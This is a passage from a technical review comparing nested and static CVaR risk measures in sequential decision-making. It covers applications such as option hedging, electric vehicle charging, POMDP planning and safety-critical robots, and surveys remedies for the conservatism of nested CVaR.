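The nested values also exceed the cost of removing the risk altogether. The seller could cover the option completely by buying the basket at the start for 100, or about 102 with interest, plus trading fees. Either the nested agents' plans are far from the best by their own criterion, or fees on extreme price paths make up much of the value.

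The nested agents do better relative to the static agent when the option has less time to run. Zhang and Godin trained agents at α = 5% on the one-year option and tested them on shorter ones. With ten months to run, the static agent's average loss in the worst 5% of runs is 4.2, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for the nested agents. With six months, the static agent averages 4.4 and the nested agents 3.6 to 4.0. With two months, the static agent averages 4.6 and the nested agents 3.6 to 3.7.

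Zhang and Godin see this as a reason to prefer time-consistent objectives. It is good evidence for using them when an agent may have to start partway through a task. However, the static agent learned to handle the last two months as part of a full year, and the test does not include a static agent trained on a two-month option. The agents also cannot observe their accumulated profit or loss, which only the static agent might need, so the experiment may understate what static CVaR can achieve.

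### A gridworld with a costly fall

In another comparison, the agents choose completely different routes. Gagne and Dayan place an agent in the top left corner of a small grid. The agent earns 3 points if it leaves on the right, where the goal is. It loses 2 if it leaves on the left, which amounts to quitting, and 15 if it falls off the bottom. Any move can make the agent slip downwards, and a move to the right is twice as likely to do so as a move to the left.

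At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads for the goal from every state, even the bottom row, where one more slip means a fall. An agent that recalculates static CVaR at every state also sets out for the goal but turns back after a slip, while the nested agent quits at the start.

The precommitted agent would also turn left if it started in the bottom row at α = 0.18. When it slips into that row from the top, it keeps going because its original plan uses a higher α there, as in the two-stage choice described earlier.

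The differences appear only over a limited range of α. Gagne and Dayan find that at lower and higher values the three agents behave much more alike, either quitting at the start or heading for the goal from every state.

Simple tasks may not reveal any difference between the ways of applying CVaR. Gagne and Dayan also analysed the choices of 792 people in a task with two decisions per round. A model with CVaR described 40% of the participants better than one based on expected values, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. This model applied CVaR afresh at each decision, and the nested and precommitted versions gave equivalent results.

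### Charging cars and running reservoirs

Many users of nested measures judge the resulting policies by other criteria. In *Practicality of Nested Risk Measures for Dynamic Electric Vehicle Charging*, Jiang and Powell (2018) investigate whether a more cautious nested objective also reduces the risks that practitioners care about, a property they call compatibility.

Jiang and Powell's example is a charging station that buys electricity at prices that change every 15 minutes. A customer leaves a car for a known time, and the station can delay charging to wait for a lower price. If the battery is not full enough when the customer returns, the station pays compensation. They used California electricity prices and estimated parking times from public garages in Santa Monica.

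At each step, the objective combines the expectation and CVaR:

(1 − λ) × expected cost + λ × CVaR_α

A higher λ gives more weight to the tail. Jiang and Powell tried 381 combinations of λ and α, with α between 5% and 95%, for each of 13 parking times from one to four hours, solving 4,953 planning problems in all. They then showed that they could recommend a combination for any limit on the risk of undercharging by fitting a model to a smaller set of results. The table gives the results of some recommended policies, with two simpler policies for comparison.

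| Policy | λ | α | Average profit | Chance that the car is at most 70% charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge continuously | – | – | $1.90 | 0% |
| Nested, risk limit 1% | 0.94 | 8.6% | $2.74 | 0.2% |
| Nested, risk limit 5% | 0.76 | 11.2% | $3.25 | 4.1% |
| Nested, risk limit 10% | 0.61 | 11% | $3.94 | 9.5% |
| Minimise expected cost | 0 | – | $11.30 | 65.5% |

Minimising expected cost is highly profitable but leaves almost two thirds of cars without an adequate charge. A cautious nested policy earns 44% more than continuous charging and almost always leaves the car adequately charged. The station's operator chooses between policies by comparing profit and undercharging, so they never have to interpret the nested value.

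Jiang and Powell prove that compatibility holds when the charger can fill the battery within one 15-minute step. In that case, more caution at any step never leaves the car with less charge. For slower chargers, they prove compatibility only when caution changes at the first step alone, and they report exceptions in numerical experiments where it changes at every step. They did not optimise static CVaR or the practical criteria directly, so a different method might earn more at the same risk of undercharging.

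Brazil's national electricity system operator uses a nested mixture of expectation and CVaR to plan hydroelectric and thermal generation each month. Jiang and Powell cite a 2015 paper by Maceira and colleagues that judged this approach by expected operating cost and the expected amount of energy not supplied. Some combinations of λ and α worked as intended, raising costs but reducing unsupplied energy. Others increased both, because the planner cut supply as a precaution. Maceira and colleagues called these an "undesirable region".

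Jiang and Powell find another such reversal in a 2013 study of the Brazilian system by Shapiro and colleagues, who compared expected cost with high quantiles of cost. They also cite Philpott and de Matos, who in 2012 applied a nested measure to hydrothermal scheduling and counted how often reservoirs fell below a minimum level, but acknowledged that minimising the nested objective is arguably different from controlling the upper tail of total annual cost. A more cautious setting can therefore make the power supply less reliable, and operators need to test each combination on the outcomes that matter to them.

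### Planning when the state is uncertain

Recent experiments apply nested CVaR to agents that cannot observe their situation exactly. Such an agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible states, and updates it after each observation. The planner searches a tree of possible future beliefs and has only a few seconds for each decision.

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, adapted two such planners, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, to minimise nested CVaR at α = 10%. Over two tasks, the adapted planners reduced nested CVaR by 17% to 51% compared with the originals, which minimise expected cost. This shows that the adapted planners improve the measure they are designed to minimise, but it is not a comparison of nested CVaR with static CVaR.

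The scoring method is also coarser than its nominal level suggests. To estimate nested CVaR, Pariente and Indelman sampled five possible next beliefs at each of three steps. With five samples and α = 10%, the estimate is the worst of the five. For normally distributed outcomes, the worst of five is on average about equal to the true CVaR at 30%.

In a later study, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), the same researchers tested nested CVaR on four tasks, with 500 runs per planner. They compared it with expected cost and with their alternative, which applies CVaR to the agent's uncertainty about its current state and then adds up the expected costs of later steps. The table gives the average number of dangerous encounters per run.

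| Task | Planner | Expected cost | Nested CVaR | CVaR of the current cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation around obstacles | PFT-DPW | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| | POMCPOW | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object | PFT-DPW | 2.83 | 3.60 | 1.78 |
| | POMCPOW | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Pursuit near dangerous areas | PFT-DPW | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| | POMCPOW | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Escape from ghosts | PFT-DPW | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
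| | POMCPOW | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Nested CVaR reduced danger in six of the eight comparisons and did not make the agents abandon their goals. In the pushing task, the nested CVaR planners reached the goal in 59% and 71% of runs, about as often as the expected-cost planners (68% and 64%). Planners that used the CVaR of the current cost had fewer collisions but reached the goal in only 27% to 33% of runs. In the navigation and pursuit tasks, every planner always reached the goal.

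These results reflect the search method as well as the objective. In the pushing task, nesting increased collisions with one planner and reduced them with the other. In the pursuit task, dangerous areas give a gain of 10 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 90 with probability 0.1, so their expected cost is zero. The nested planners average the cost within each step, so their objective does not penalize entering these areas. It therefore does not explain the drop from 4.03 to 0.02 encounters, which may come from sampling noise or from tuning, since Pariente and Indelman tuned every planner to do well on the CVaR of the current cost.

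None of the planners minimised static CVaR, but the later study used it as one of its scores. The planners that used the CVaR of the current cost had the best static CVaR in all four tasks, which again suggests that the ease of the search can matter as much as the objective.

### Comparing at equal α

The studies measured different things, and only three of them set nested CVaR against static CVaR.

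| Application | Alternatives to nested CVaR | What the study measured | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension guarantee | Static CVaR, mixtures with the expectation | Required capital | 1% |
| Option hedging | Static CVaR | Profit, losses and risk values | 1% to 7.5% |
| Gridworld | Static CVaR, precommitted or recalculated | Choice of route | 18% |
| Car charging | Expected cost, continuous charging | Profit and undercharging | 5% to 95% |
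| Planning under uncertainty about the state | Expected cost, CVaR of the current cost | Dangerous encounters and goals reached | 10% |

Comparing measures at the same α is reasonable when a rule already fixes α. An insurer subject to a 1% standard may want to know what would happen if the regulator applied that standard every year, which the pension table shows. But the same α does not represent the same degree of caution under different measures, so the comparison is unfair when the aim is to find out which measure leads to better decisions.

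In the gridworld, the nested agent quits at α = 0.18, but at high enough α it heads for the goal from every state, as the precommitted agent does at α = 0.18. The difference between the two therefore depends on the choice of α and does not show that a nested agent must be timid.

In the pension model, to require the same capital as static CVaR at 1%, nested CVaR would need an α of about 47% for the 10-year contract, 62% for the 20-year and 76% for the 45-year. No single conversion works even within this simple model, because the matching α depends on the maturity.

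The hedging experiment tested only values of α that are very strict for daily steps. In the earlier example with normally distributed costs, daily steps needed an α of about 95% to match a yearly CVaR at 5%, but Zhang and Godin tested no α above 7.5%. Their nested agents generally had smaller losses in the worst 5% of runs when trained with a higher α, so part of the agents' disadvantage may come from these strict settings.

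The choice of score can also make the comparison unfair. No agent can beat a perfectly trained static agent on static CVaR at the level α used in that agent's training, or a perfectly trained nested agent on nested CVaR. A fairer test would vary α for both kinds of agent and compare their practical risk at the same average profit. Jiang and Powell's charging study provides this range of results for nested policies, but the test also needs static policies for the same station.

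## Ways to reduce the conservatism and what each gives up

The simplest way to make nested CVaR less conservative is to keep the recursion and raise α. Other methods use a different measure at each step, relax the consistency requirement, or return to static CVaR and enlarge the state space.

### Milder levels at each step

For a run of T steps, one can set every step's level to α^(1/T). The product of the levels is then α, so nested CVaR never exceeds static CVaR at α. The agent can still plan backwards on the original state space, and its plans remain time-consistent.

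For ten steps and α = 5%, the one-step level is about 74%. With independent normal costs, this level lowers the nested margin from 20.6σ to 4.4σ, below the static margin of 6.5σ. A level of about 59% would match the static margin, but only for normal costs. The table compares three ten-step processes.

| Process | Static CVaR at 5% | Nested CVaR at 74% | One-step level that matches static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
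| Independent normal costs (margin above the mean) | 6.5σ | 4.4σ | 59% |
| Each step has a 0.1% chance of an accident that costs 1 | 0.2 | 0.013 | 5% |
| A cost of 1 occurs only if ten 50% draws all go wrong | 0.02 | 0.02 | 74% |

Accidents are so rare in the second process that static CVaR's 5% tail contains all of them, and static and nested CVaR at 5% both weight each accident at 20 times its probability. At 74%, nested CVaR weights each at 1.35 times its probability. An agent whose level is set for ordinary fluctuations may therefore be almost indifferent to rare accidents.

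In the earlier example of a normal yearly cost with standard deviation S, the static margin at 5% is 2.06S. With a level of α^(1/T) at each step, the nested margin is 1.32S for monthly steps and 0.43S for daily steps. This margin approaches zero as the steps shrink, whereas with a fixed α at each step it grows without limit.

Iancu and colleagues show that, for two steps and small α on a uniform tree, nested CVaR gives its closest lower bound on static CVaR when both steps use √α. The closest bound is the one with the smallest worst-case ratio of static CVaR to the bound. With 20 branches per node and α = 5%, static CVaR can still be 4.5 times the bound, which happens when one branch at the first step leads to a certain loss and the others lead to none. The best upper bound can be 20 times static CVaR on the same tree, so the lower bound is tighter, but it can understate the risk.

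In *An Algorithm for Sequential Tail Value at Risk for path-independent payoffs*, Roorda (2009) objects that levels such as α^(1/T) set in advance how cautious to be in each period, regardless of when a particular plan is exposed to risk.

### Mixing in expectations

Another remedy is to keep α low but mix CVaR with the expectation at each step, giving CVaR a weight of λ and the expectation 1 − λ. Jiang and Powell used this mixture for car charging. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) uses it in reinforcement learning and lets both λ and α vary from step to step.

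With the mixture, the adversary can multiply an outcome's probability by any factor from 1 − λ to 1 − λ + λ/α. Good outcomes therefore always keep some weight, and the value no longer equals the worst case when a bad branch has probability α. In the tree where Gagne and Dayan's nested agent accepted a sure loss of 4 by going left, an agent with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1 goes right, because its risk value is −0.44 for going right and 4 for going left.

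For T independent normal steps, the mixture matches the static margin when λ = 1/√T. With ten steps, λ is 0.32, and the adversary can multiply a bad outcome's probability by 7 at each step. The accident process from the table then has a value of 0.07, which is below the static 0.2 but much more cautious than the 0.013 obtained by raising α. The per-step limits on the adversary still compound, and λ has to change whenever the number of steps does.

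One can also use CVaR at a single step and the expectation at all the others. This never exceeds static CVaR, but it can miss most of the risk. For the ten normal steps, the margin is only 2.1σ. The choice of step also matters, as an example from Iancu and colleagues shows. It has two steps, each with two equally likely branches, and α = 50%. If the first step determines whether a cost of 1 occurs, CVaR at the first step gives 1 and CVaR at the second gives 0.5. If the second step determines it, the two values swap. Static CVaR is 1 in both cases.

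### Adding up expected tail averages

Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli (2015), in *Risk aversion in multistage stochastic programming*, study measures that apply CVaR to each step's own cost and then take the expectation over everything that came before:

C₁ + CVaR_α(C₂) + E( CVaR_α(C₃) ) + … + E( CVaR_α(C_T) )

Each CVaR after the first is conditional on the information available one step before the cost. Such measures are called expected conditional risk measures, and they extend a proposal by Pflug and Ruszczyński.

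This formula never takes a tail average of another tail average, so a remote danger does not gain weight at every step. In Gagne and Dayan's tree, the state just before the possible loss of 5 has a CVaR of 5, but the agent reaches it with a probability of only 0.001. Going right therefore has a value of 0.005, the same as under static CVaR. For independent steps, however, the formula gives the sum of the one-step CVaRs, as nesting does, so the margin for the ten normal steps remains 20.6σ.

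The conditioning matters for consistency. Adding up the CVaR of each step's cost as seen from the start would be simpler, but Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli use an inventory problem to show what can go wrong. Demand in the first selling period is 5 or 10, and in the second it is 3 or 7 after a 5, and 1 or 12 after a 10. With α close to 0, the simpler sum leads the seller to order only 6 units, to protect against a demand of 5 followed by 1, which cannot occur. Minimising the worst total cost leads to an order of 11.

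Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli call a measure consistent if some plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal when the agent solves the problem again later. They offer a proof that expected conditional risk measures have this property, but the property can fail when the agent chooses when to pay. Suppose a fault appears with probability 5%, and the repair costs 10 immediately or 12 one step later. At α = 5%, paying immediately has a value of 10 at the start, because the fault makes up the worst 5% of outcomes. Waiting has a value of only 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, because the later payment is certain one step before it is due, so only its expectation counts. The best plan at the start is therefore to wait, but once the fault appears, the agent compares 10 with 12 and pays immediately. The proof is wrong because it treats a single plan as the best in every state.

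A narrower form of consistency does hold. Gambaro (2024), in *The capital-on-capital cost in solvency II risk margin*, uses a similar sum for insurance and compares only cash flows that are identical up to the later date. If two such cash flows have the same value at that date, they have the same value today. This condition doesn't cover the repair, because waiting changes the payments before the later date.

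Gambaro also measures how much iteration adds to the risk margin that European insurers must hold to cover the cost of providing regulatory capital until their contracts end. Iterating the one-year valuation makes the margin cover the risk that future margins will rise, as well as the risk in the contracts. For a portfolio of life insurance linked to shares, this addition makes up 5% of the margin at 30 years and 12% at 40 years. These figures are small compared with the pension results for nested CVaR, probably because the margin charges only 6% of the required capital each year. The capital rule also uses VaR, not CVaR.

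The expected conditional version of CVaR is convenient to compute. Each CVaR becomes a minimisation over a reserve, which the agent sets one step before the cost arrives, so the problem has an ordinary expected-cost objective with a few extra variables. Standard software can solve it. Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli did this for a Dutch pension fund with four decision stages and 1,000 scenarios. The fund's sponsor must pay in extra money when assets fall too low. The policy that minimised expected cost avoided such payments at the second stage in about 60% of scenarios, and the five risk-averse policies did so in about 70% to 80%. But under all five, participants had to contribute the maximum of 21% at the first stage instead of 13%.

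### A weaker form of consistency

Roorda and Schumacher limit how conservative the measure can be over the whole horizon, but give up the recursion. Their measure, sequential tail value-at-risk, satisfies sequential consistency, which requires today's risk value to lie within the range of tomorrow's possible values. The risk value can therefore never be certain to rise or certain to fall.

Static CVaR violates this condition. In an example by Roorda, restated here in costs, each of two steps goes up with probability 3/4 and down with probability 1/4. The cost is 1 after two ups, 2 after two downs and 0 otherwise. At α = 50%, static CVaR is 1.125 at the start and 1 after the first step, whether that step was up or down. The agent therefore knows from the start that its risk value will fall.

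The fall occurs because the static adversary is too selective within the down branch. It keeps only the run with two downs, which is the worst quarter of that branch, whereas CVaR at 50% would average over the worst half. Sequential tail value-at-risk adds a limit at every node. The adversary can multiply the probability of a run by at most 1/α times the average multiplier of all runs through that node. At the start the average is 1, so this is the ordinary limit of static CVaR. At later nodes the limit prevents the adversary from being more selective than CVaR at α, calculated from that node. In the example, the sequential value is 1 at both dates.

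Because the static limit still applies to the whole run, the sequential value never exceeds static CVaR. Roorda describes it as the most conservative sequentially consistent measure with this property. In a four-step example with α = 37.5% and costs defined as 4 minus the payoff, the expected cost is 1.06, the sequential value is 1.92 and static CVaR is 2. Nested CVaR is 3, the highest possible cost, because every branch has a probability of 50%, which is more than α.

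An agent can still abandon its plan under the weaker condition. In Gagne and Dayan's two-stage choice, the plan with the gamble has a sequential value of 1.3 at the start, and the plan with the safe option has 2. At the second stage the values are 4 and 2, so the agent changes its mind, as it would under static CVaR. The condition still holds because 1.3 lies between the possible later values of 0 and 4. Roorda considers the loss of the full recursion acceptable, and perhaps desirable, for capital requirements, but not for prices.

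Computation also becomes harder. Roorda's algorithm evaluates a given position on a tree with two branches per node, but does not choose the best policy. It makes repeated backward passes, at most one per distinct node. The value depends on how outcomes unfold over the tree, so it is not a tail average of the total cost either.

### Static CVaR with a larger state

A precommitted policy keeps static CVaR as the objective. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes such a policy as always evaluating risk from the perspective of a privileged initial state. The agent must remember enough about the past to evaluate its current situation from that perspective.

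Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that an agent can minimise the CVaR of its total cost by dynamic programming if the state includes one extra number. Their method uses the minimisation formula for CVaR, in which a reserve z covers part of the total cost. For a fixed z, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which the total exceeds z. The extra number is the reserve left after the costs so far. A final search over z gives the best policy for the chosen α.

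The remaining reserve also determines how cautious the agent is. At any point, the agent acts as if it were applying CVaR to the remaining costs at a new level, equal to the current probability that the run will end in the original tail. This holds exactly for continuous costs. For the ten normal steps with α = 5%, the original tail begins 5.2σ above the expected total. The table shows the new level after five steps.

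| Costs so far, compared with their expectation | Effective α for the remaining steps |
|---|---|
| 3σ lower | 0.01% |
| Equal | 1% |
| 3σ higher | 16% |
| 6σ higher | 64% |

Good luck makes the agent more cautious, because only extreme further costs could still put the run in the tail. After bad luck, a growing share of the possible outcomes lies in the tail, and once the reserve is gone, every further unit of cost counts equally, so the agent minimises expected cost. This is correct for static CVaR at the original level, but it means that an agent that has already suffered large losses stops giving extra weight to even larger ones.

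The extra variable increases the computation needed for planning, as *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes for enlarged state spaces in general. It also causes a technical problem over infinite horizons with discounting. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) shows that Bäuerle and Ott's update converges to the correct value only from a restricted class of unbounded starting functions. Because the update adds no cost at individual steps and multiplies the estimated future value by the discount factor, any bounded estimate shrinks to zero.

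Muni and colleagues instead record the amount each step adds to the overshoot. Ignoring discounting, suppose the reserve is 3 and the next two costs are 5 and 4. The first cost exceeds the reserve by 2, so the agent records 2. The reserve is now exhausted, so the agent records the full second cost of 4. The recorded amounts sum to 6, the amount by which the total cost of 9 exceeds the reserve. With this change, every update multiplies the error by at most the discount factor from any bounded starting point, and the agent receives a signal at every step.

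In practice, the method has to round the reserve to a grid. The bound on the resulting error is proportional to the grid spacing divided by α, so a more cautious agent, which has a smaller α, needs a finer grid to keep the same bound. Muni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing terrain with craters, using 5,000 reserve levels for each position. A single run produced policies for every α. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route at an α between 0.5 and 0.6.

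Chow and colleagues' algorithm tracks α itself, which seems more convenient because α always lies between 0 and 1. But the decomposition the algorithm relies on can fail when the agent's actions depend on the tracked level.

An agent with α = 50% incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.5. Otherwise, it chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. Static CVaR is 3 if it takes the certain cost and 2.5 if it gambles. In the dynamic programme, the adversary first raises the probability of reaching the choice to some y, which also becomes the CVaR level at that choice. The agent then takes the certain cost if y is below 2/3 and gambles if y is above it. The adversary maximises the expected cost by setting y = 2/3, which gives 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 ≈ 2.33. No policy achieves this value, because in the calculation the agent responds to a change in probabilities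 that exists only in the adversary's reweighting. The two actions tie at y = 2/3, so the agent may also choose the certain cost, which has a static CVaR of 3.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the known failures of this approach to such mismatches and prove that any error in the calculated value makes it too favourable. They also prove that a better algorithm could not make the approach yield one policy that works for all starting levels. In their example, runs that start at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 reach the same state with the same tracked level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each target α. Tracking the remaining reserve avoids this conflict, so Muni and colleagues can cover all levels in one run.

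### The entropic measure

Without discounting, the entropic risk measure has the same static and nested values, but unlike conditional value-at-risk, it is not an average over the tail. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that it is time-consistent only if its parameter γ stays constant over time.

Another drawback is that the effect of γ depends on the size of the losses. With γ = 1, a 1% chance of losing 1 has an entropic value of 0.017, close to its expected cost of 0.01, while a 1% chance of losing 10 has a value of 5.4. CVaR at 5% gives 0.2 and 2, in proportion to the loss. The entropic measure is therefore not coherent, and changing the currency requires changing γ. It is also infinite for costs with sufficiently heavy tails, even when their CVaR is finite.

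The entropic measure's dependence on scale also causes a problem with discounting, for which *RASR* (2022) considers positive homogeneity important. Applying the measure with parameter γ to a cost discounted by a factor d is the same as applying it with parameter dγ to the undiscounted cost and then discounting the result. With d = 0.99, the original plan uses only 37% of the initial γ after 100 steps. An agent that replans at that point with the full γ will be more cautious than it originally planned to be.

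Although the entropic value is not a tail average, it can bound one. For any γ,

static CVaR_α ≤ entropic value + ln(1/α)/γ

The static adversary can multiply any probability by at most 1/α, so the relative entropy of its reweighted distribution is at most ln(1/α). The bound then follows from the penalty form of the entropic measure. For the ten normal steps at α = 5%, the best γ gives a margin of 7.7σ, close to the static 6.5σ and far below the nested 20.6σ. The agent can compute the bound on the original state space by solving the problem for several values of γ. But the bound is looser for rare events. For the accident process it is 0.86, more than four times the static value of 0.2.

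| Remedy | Time-consistent | Readable as a tail statement | Solvable on the original state space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested CVaR at level α^(1/T) | Yes | No, only a lower bound on static CVaR | Yes |
| Expectation and CVaR mixed at each step | Yes | No | Yes |
| CVaR at one step, expectation at the others | Yes | No, only a lower bound on static CVaR | Yes |
| Expected conditional CVaR | Only for plans with the same costs in between | Only for each step's own cost | No, adds a reserve for the next cost |
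| Sequential tail value-at-risk | No, only sequentially consistent | No | No, one backward pass is not enough |
| Static CVaR with precommitment | No, the agent must stay committed | Yes | No, adds the remaining reserve |
| Entropic measure | Yes, without discounting | No, but it gives an upper bound on static CVaR | Yes |

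## Whether the conservatism suits safety-critical agents

The conservatism of nested CVaR, which the remedies above treat as a fault, may be a reason to choose it for an agent whose mistakes can kill people. Rigter argues that passengers and regulators would find it more convincing if the designers of a self-driving car had made it act conservatively even in unlikely situations, although the car would be slower or less versatile. This argument supports caution in general, but anyone arguing for nested CVaR must also show that its particular kind of caution prevents disasters.

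### Protection at every stage

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that static CVaR is suitable for finance, where a bad situation only raises the cost. They recommend nested CVaR for tasks where some states are unacceptable, such as clinical treatment or the control of an unmanned helicopter. They assume that such an agent must guard against catastrophe at every stage, not only in the total, and that minimising nested CVaR leads to plans with a lower probability of catastrophe.

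They illustrate the second premise with two medical treatments at α = 5%. Each treatment has two stages, and a complication can occur at either. A full cure has a cost of 0, and death, which follows two complications, has a cost of 1. With the first treatment, each stage has a 5% chance of a complication, and a single complication has a cost of 0.4. With the second, the chance at each stage is 1%, and a single complication has a cost of 0.5.

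The second treatment has the lower death rate and is better under both nested and static CVaR. Its nested CVaR is 0.2, compared with 1 for the first treatment, where a complication fills the worst 5% at both stages. Its static CVaR is also 0.2, compared with 0.43 for the first. Du and colleagues conclude that static CVaR favours the first treatment because they miscalculate the second treatment's value as 0.501. They assume that everyone in the worst 5% has a complication, but only 1.99% of patients on the second treatment do.

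Raising the second treatment's complication rate to 2.5% produces the contrast they intended:

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a complication at each stage | 5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of death | 0.25% | 0.0625% |
| Chance of a full cure | 90.25% | 95.06% |
| Expected cost | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| Static CVaR at 5% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Nested CVaR at 5% | 1 | 0.50 |

Static CVaR now favours the treatment that has four times the death rate and is also worse on average. Almost all patients in the 5% tail have a single complication, and the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 for them outweighs the extra deaths. But this result depends on assigning death only twice the cost of an incomplete recovery. If the cost of death is raised above about 2.9 and the other costs are unchanged, static CVaR favours the second treatment too. A designer who considers death unacceptable can therefore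 express this by assigning it a higher cost.

In other cases the second premise is false. Nested CVaR ranks the earlier single component above a safer pair with a backup. It would also rank an operation that kills 4% of patients and immediately cures the rest, with a nested value of 0.8, above the first treatment, which kills 0.25%. α is not a limit on the probability of death in either measure.

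If all catastrophes are equally bad and nothing else matters, the agent can minimise their probability. This is an expected-cost problem in which a catastrophe has cost 1, so it needs no α, and its solution is time-consistent. CVaR becomes useful when catastrophes differ in severity or when the agent must weigh them against ordinary costs.

The helicopter example concerns the first premise. A sensing or control failure may stop the helicopter from taking its intended action at any moment, and Du and colleagues want a policy that prevents a crash even then. Suppose a failure has a 0.1% chance at each step. At α = 5%, nested CVaR gives a failure a weight of at most 2%, so it does not enforce this requirement. At α = 0.1%, it can treat a failure as certain at every step, but a helicopter whose controls never respond may crash under any policy. A rule that no single failure may cause a crash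 is closer to the model described earlier, in which the adversary can act only a fixed number of times.

Researchers also don't agree that static CVaR belongs in finance and nested CVaR in medicine. Godbout and Durand, who study static CVaR, give the example of planning a surgical path to an organ without passing too close to an artery or nerve. Pariente and Indelman cite Du and colleagues for the claim that nested CVaR ensures safety, but they also choose it because it takes less computation.

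### Agents that replan

A different argument rests on the fact that robots reassess risk as they go. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit large enough to cover the costs each robot might cause, and they ask what rules the deposit should follow. For tasks with several steps, they want assessments made at different times to agree, so they recommend nesting a one-step measure such as CVaR. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) also treats this agreement as a key property of risk measures for sequential tasks.

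Majumdar and Pavone warn that a robot without time consistency may deliberately seek losses, or consider a state dangerous when it is favourable under every possible development. Their example uses static CVaR at α = 2/3 and treats a plan as acceptable if its risk value is at most 0. The same problem occurs in a smaller tree, where a coin toss leads either to a certain cost of 0 or to a draw that costs 2 with probability 1/3 and gains 2 otherwise. Static CVaR is 0 after either result of the toss, so the plan is acceptable then. Before the toss it is 0.5, so the robot rejects a plan that it is certain to find acceptable one step later.

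That mistake is at least on the cautious side. The reverse case, as in Gagne and Dayan's two-stage choice, is more worrying for safety. Designers may approve a plan because its static CVaR is low, and the robot may then abandon the plan and do something they never assessed.

*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* points out that precommitment also makes choices time-consistent. An operator who cares about the total cost of each mission has good reason to build this commitment into a machine.

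The same work compares the resulting behaviour in a simulated grid with a lava pit along the direct route to the goal. The nested agent heads straight for the far edge before crossing. The precommitted agent takes a riskier route at first, but if it survives, it stays further from the pit near the end.

A precommitted agent becomes less cautious after bad luck. This may be acceptable when one owner bears all the losses, but a taxi's tenth passenger has no reason to accept more danger because the first nine had bad trips. Treating each trip as a separate run would avoid this.

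Precommitment also requires a meaningful starting point, which a household robot that operates for years may not have. An agent that restarts after a fault may lose its record of past costs, which precommitment needs but nested CVaR does not.

However, Majumdar and Pavone also propose that tasks with the same distribution of costs should require the same deposit, a rule they think should arguably hold throughout robotics. Nested CVaR does not follow this rule, so the agency could demand a much larger deposit for damage that takes two successive failures than for equally likely damage from a single failure.

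Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that nested values are harder to interpret and leave open whether the conflict between time consistency and interpretability is avoidable. If interpretability means that the value depends only on the distribution of the total cost, Shapiro's theorem from the earlier section on law invariance shows that the only composed coherent measures that avoid the conflict are the expectation and the worst case.

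### Errors that recur at every step

The case for nesting is stronger when the main danger is an inaccurate model. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) studies offline reinforcement learning, where a single action can take the agent into a region that its data do not cover. The paper argues that the agent should therefore avoid uncertainty at each step, and it uses nested risk measures to do so.

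The method trains several neural-network models on the same data. For each simulated action, it draws possible next states from the models, then picks one using the adversary's altered probabilities, so bad transitions occur more often than the models predict. A standard learning algorithm then trains the agent on a mix of these simulated runs and real data. Because of the real data, the agent only approximately minimises nested risk.

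Using several models addresses a weakness described earlier, which is that nested CVaR adds nothing for an action whose outcome a single model wrongly treats as certain. The models tend to disagree where they have little data, and nested CVaR penalises this disagreement in the same way as random variation. Suppose that each model's prediction is normal with standard deviation σ_A, and that the models' means vary with standard deviation σ_E. If the value is linear in the next state, the penalty is proportional to

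√(σ_A² + σ_E²)

The formula adds no penalty for a mistake that all the models share, because σ_E is then zero. It also penalizes disagreement less when randomness is high. Raising σ_E from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the square root when σ_A = 0, but only 0.16 when σ_A = 3.

The table shows results for two simulated tasks. In one, the agent exchanges currency at a random rate before a deadline, and in the other, it chooses doses of two HIV drugs. The scores are rewards, so higher is better.

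| Score | Full method with CVaR | Without risk aversion | With a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency, worst 10% of runs | 64.0 | 31.4 | 61.3 |
| Currency, all runs | 78.8 | 99.7 | 80.1 |
| HIV treatment, worst 10% of runs | 53.9 | 41.2 | 47.3 |
| HIV treatment, all runs | 73.5 | 56.7 | 64.3 |

Risk aversion doubles the score in the worst tenth of currency runs but lowers the average by about a fifth. In HIV treatment, it improves both scores. In the currency task, the version with a single model keeps most of the benefit, so most of the gain comes from avoiding random exchange-rate losses rather than model error.

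Rigter and colleagues also tested simulated hopping and walking robots subject to random pushes, using 12 datasets. Training without risk aversion failed on three. On eight of the other nine, the full method had a better average over the worst tenth of runs than the version without risk aversion. It did less well on some datasets that included expert behaviour. For a walking robot under strong pushes, it scored 10.8, compared with 60.2 for a method that has no risk aversion but keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour.

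These results support using nested CVaR to train agents more than using it to specify how much risk is acceptable. Rigter and colleagues chose α for each dataset by testing agents in the target environment, which may be too dangerous in a real application. They scored the agents by static CVaR because they found it unclear how to evaluate performance under nested risk.

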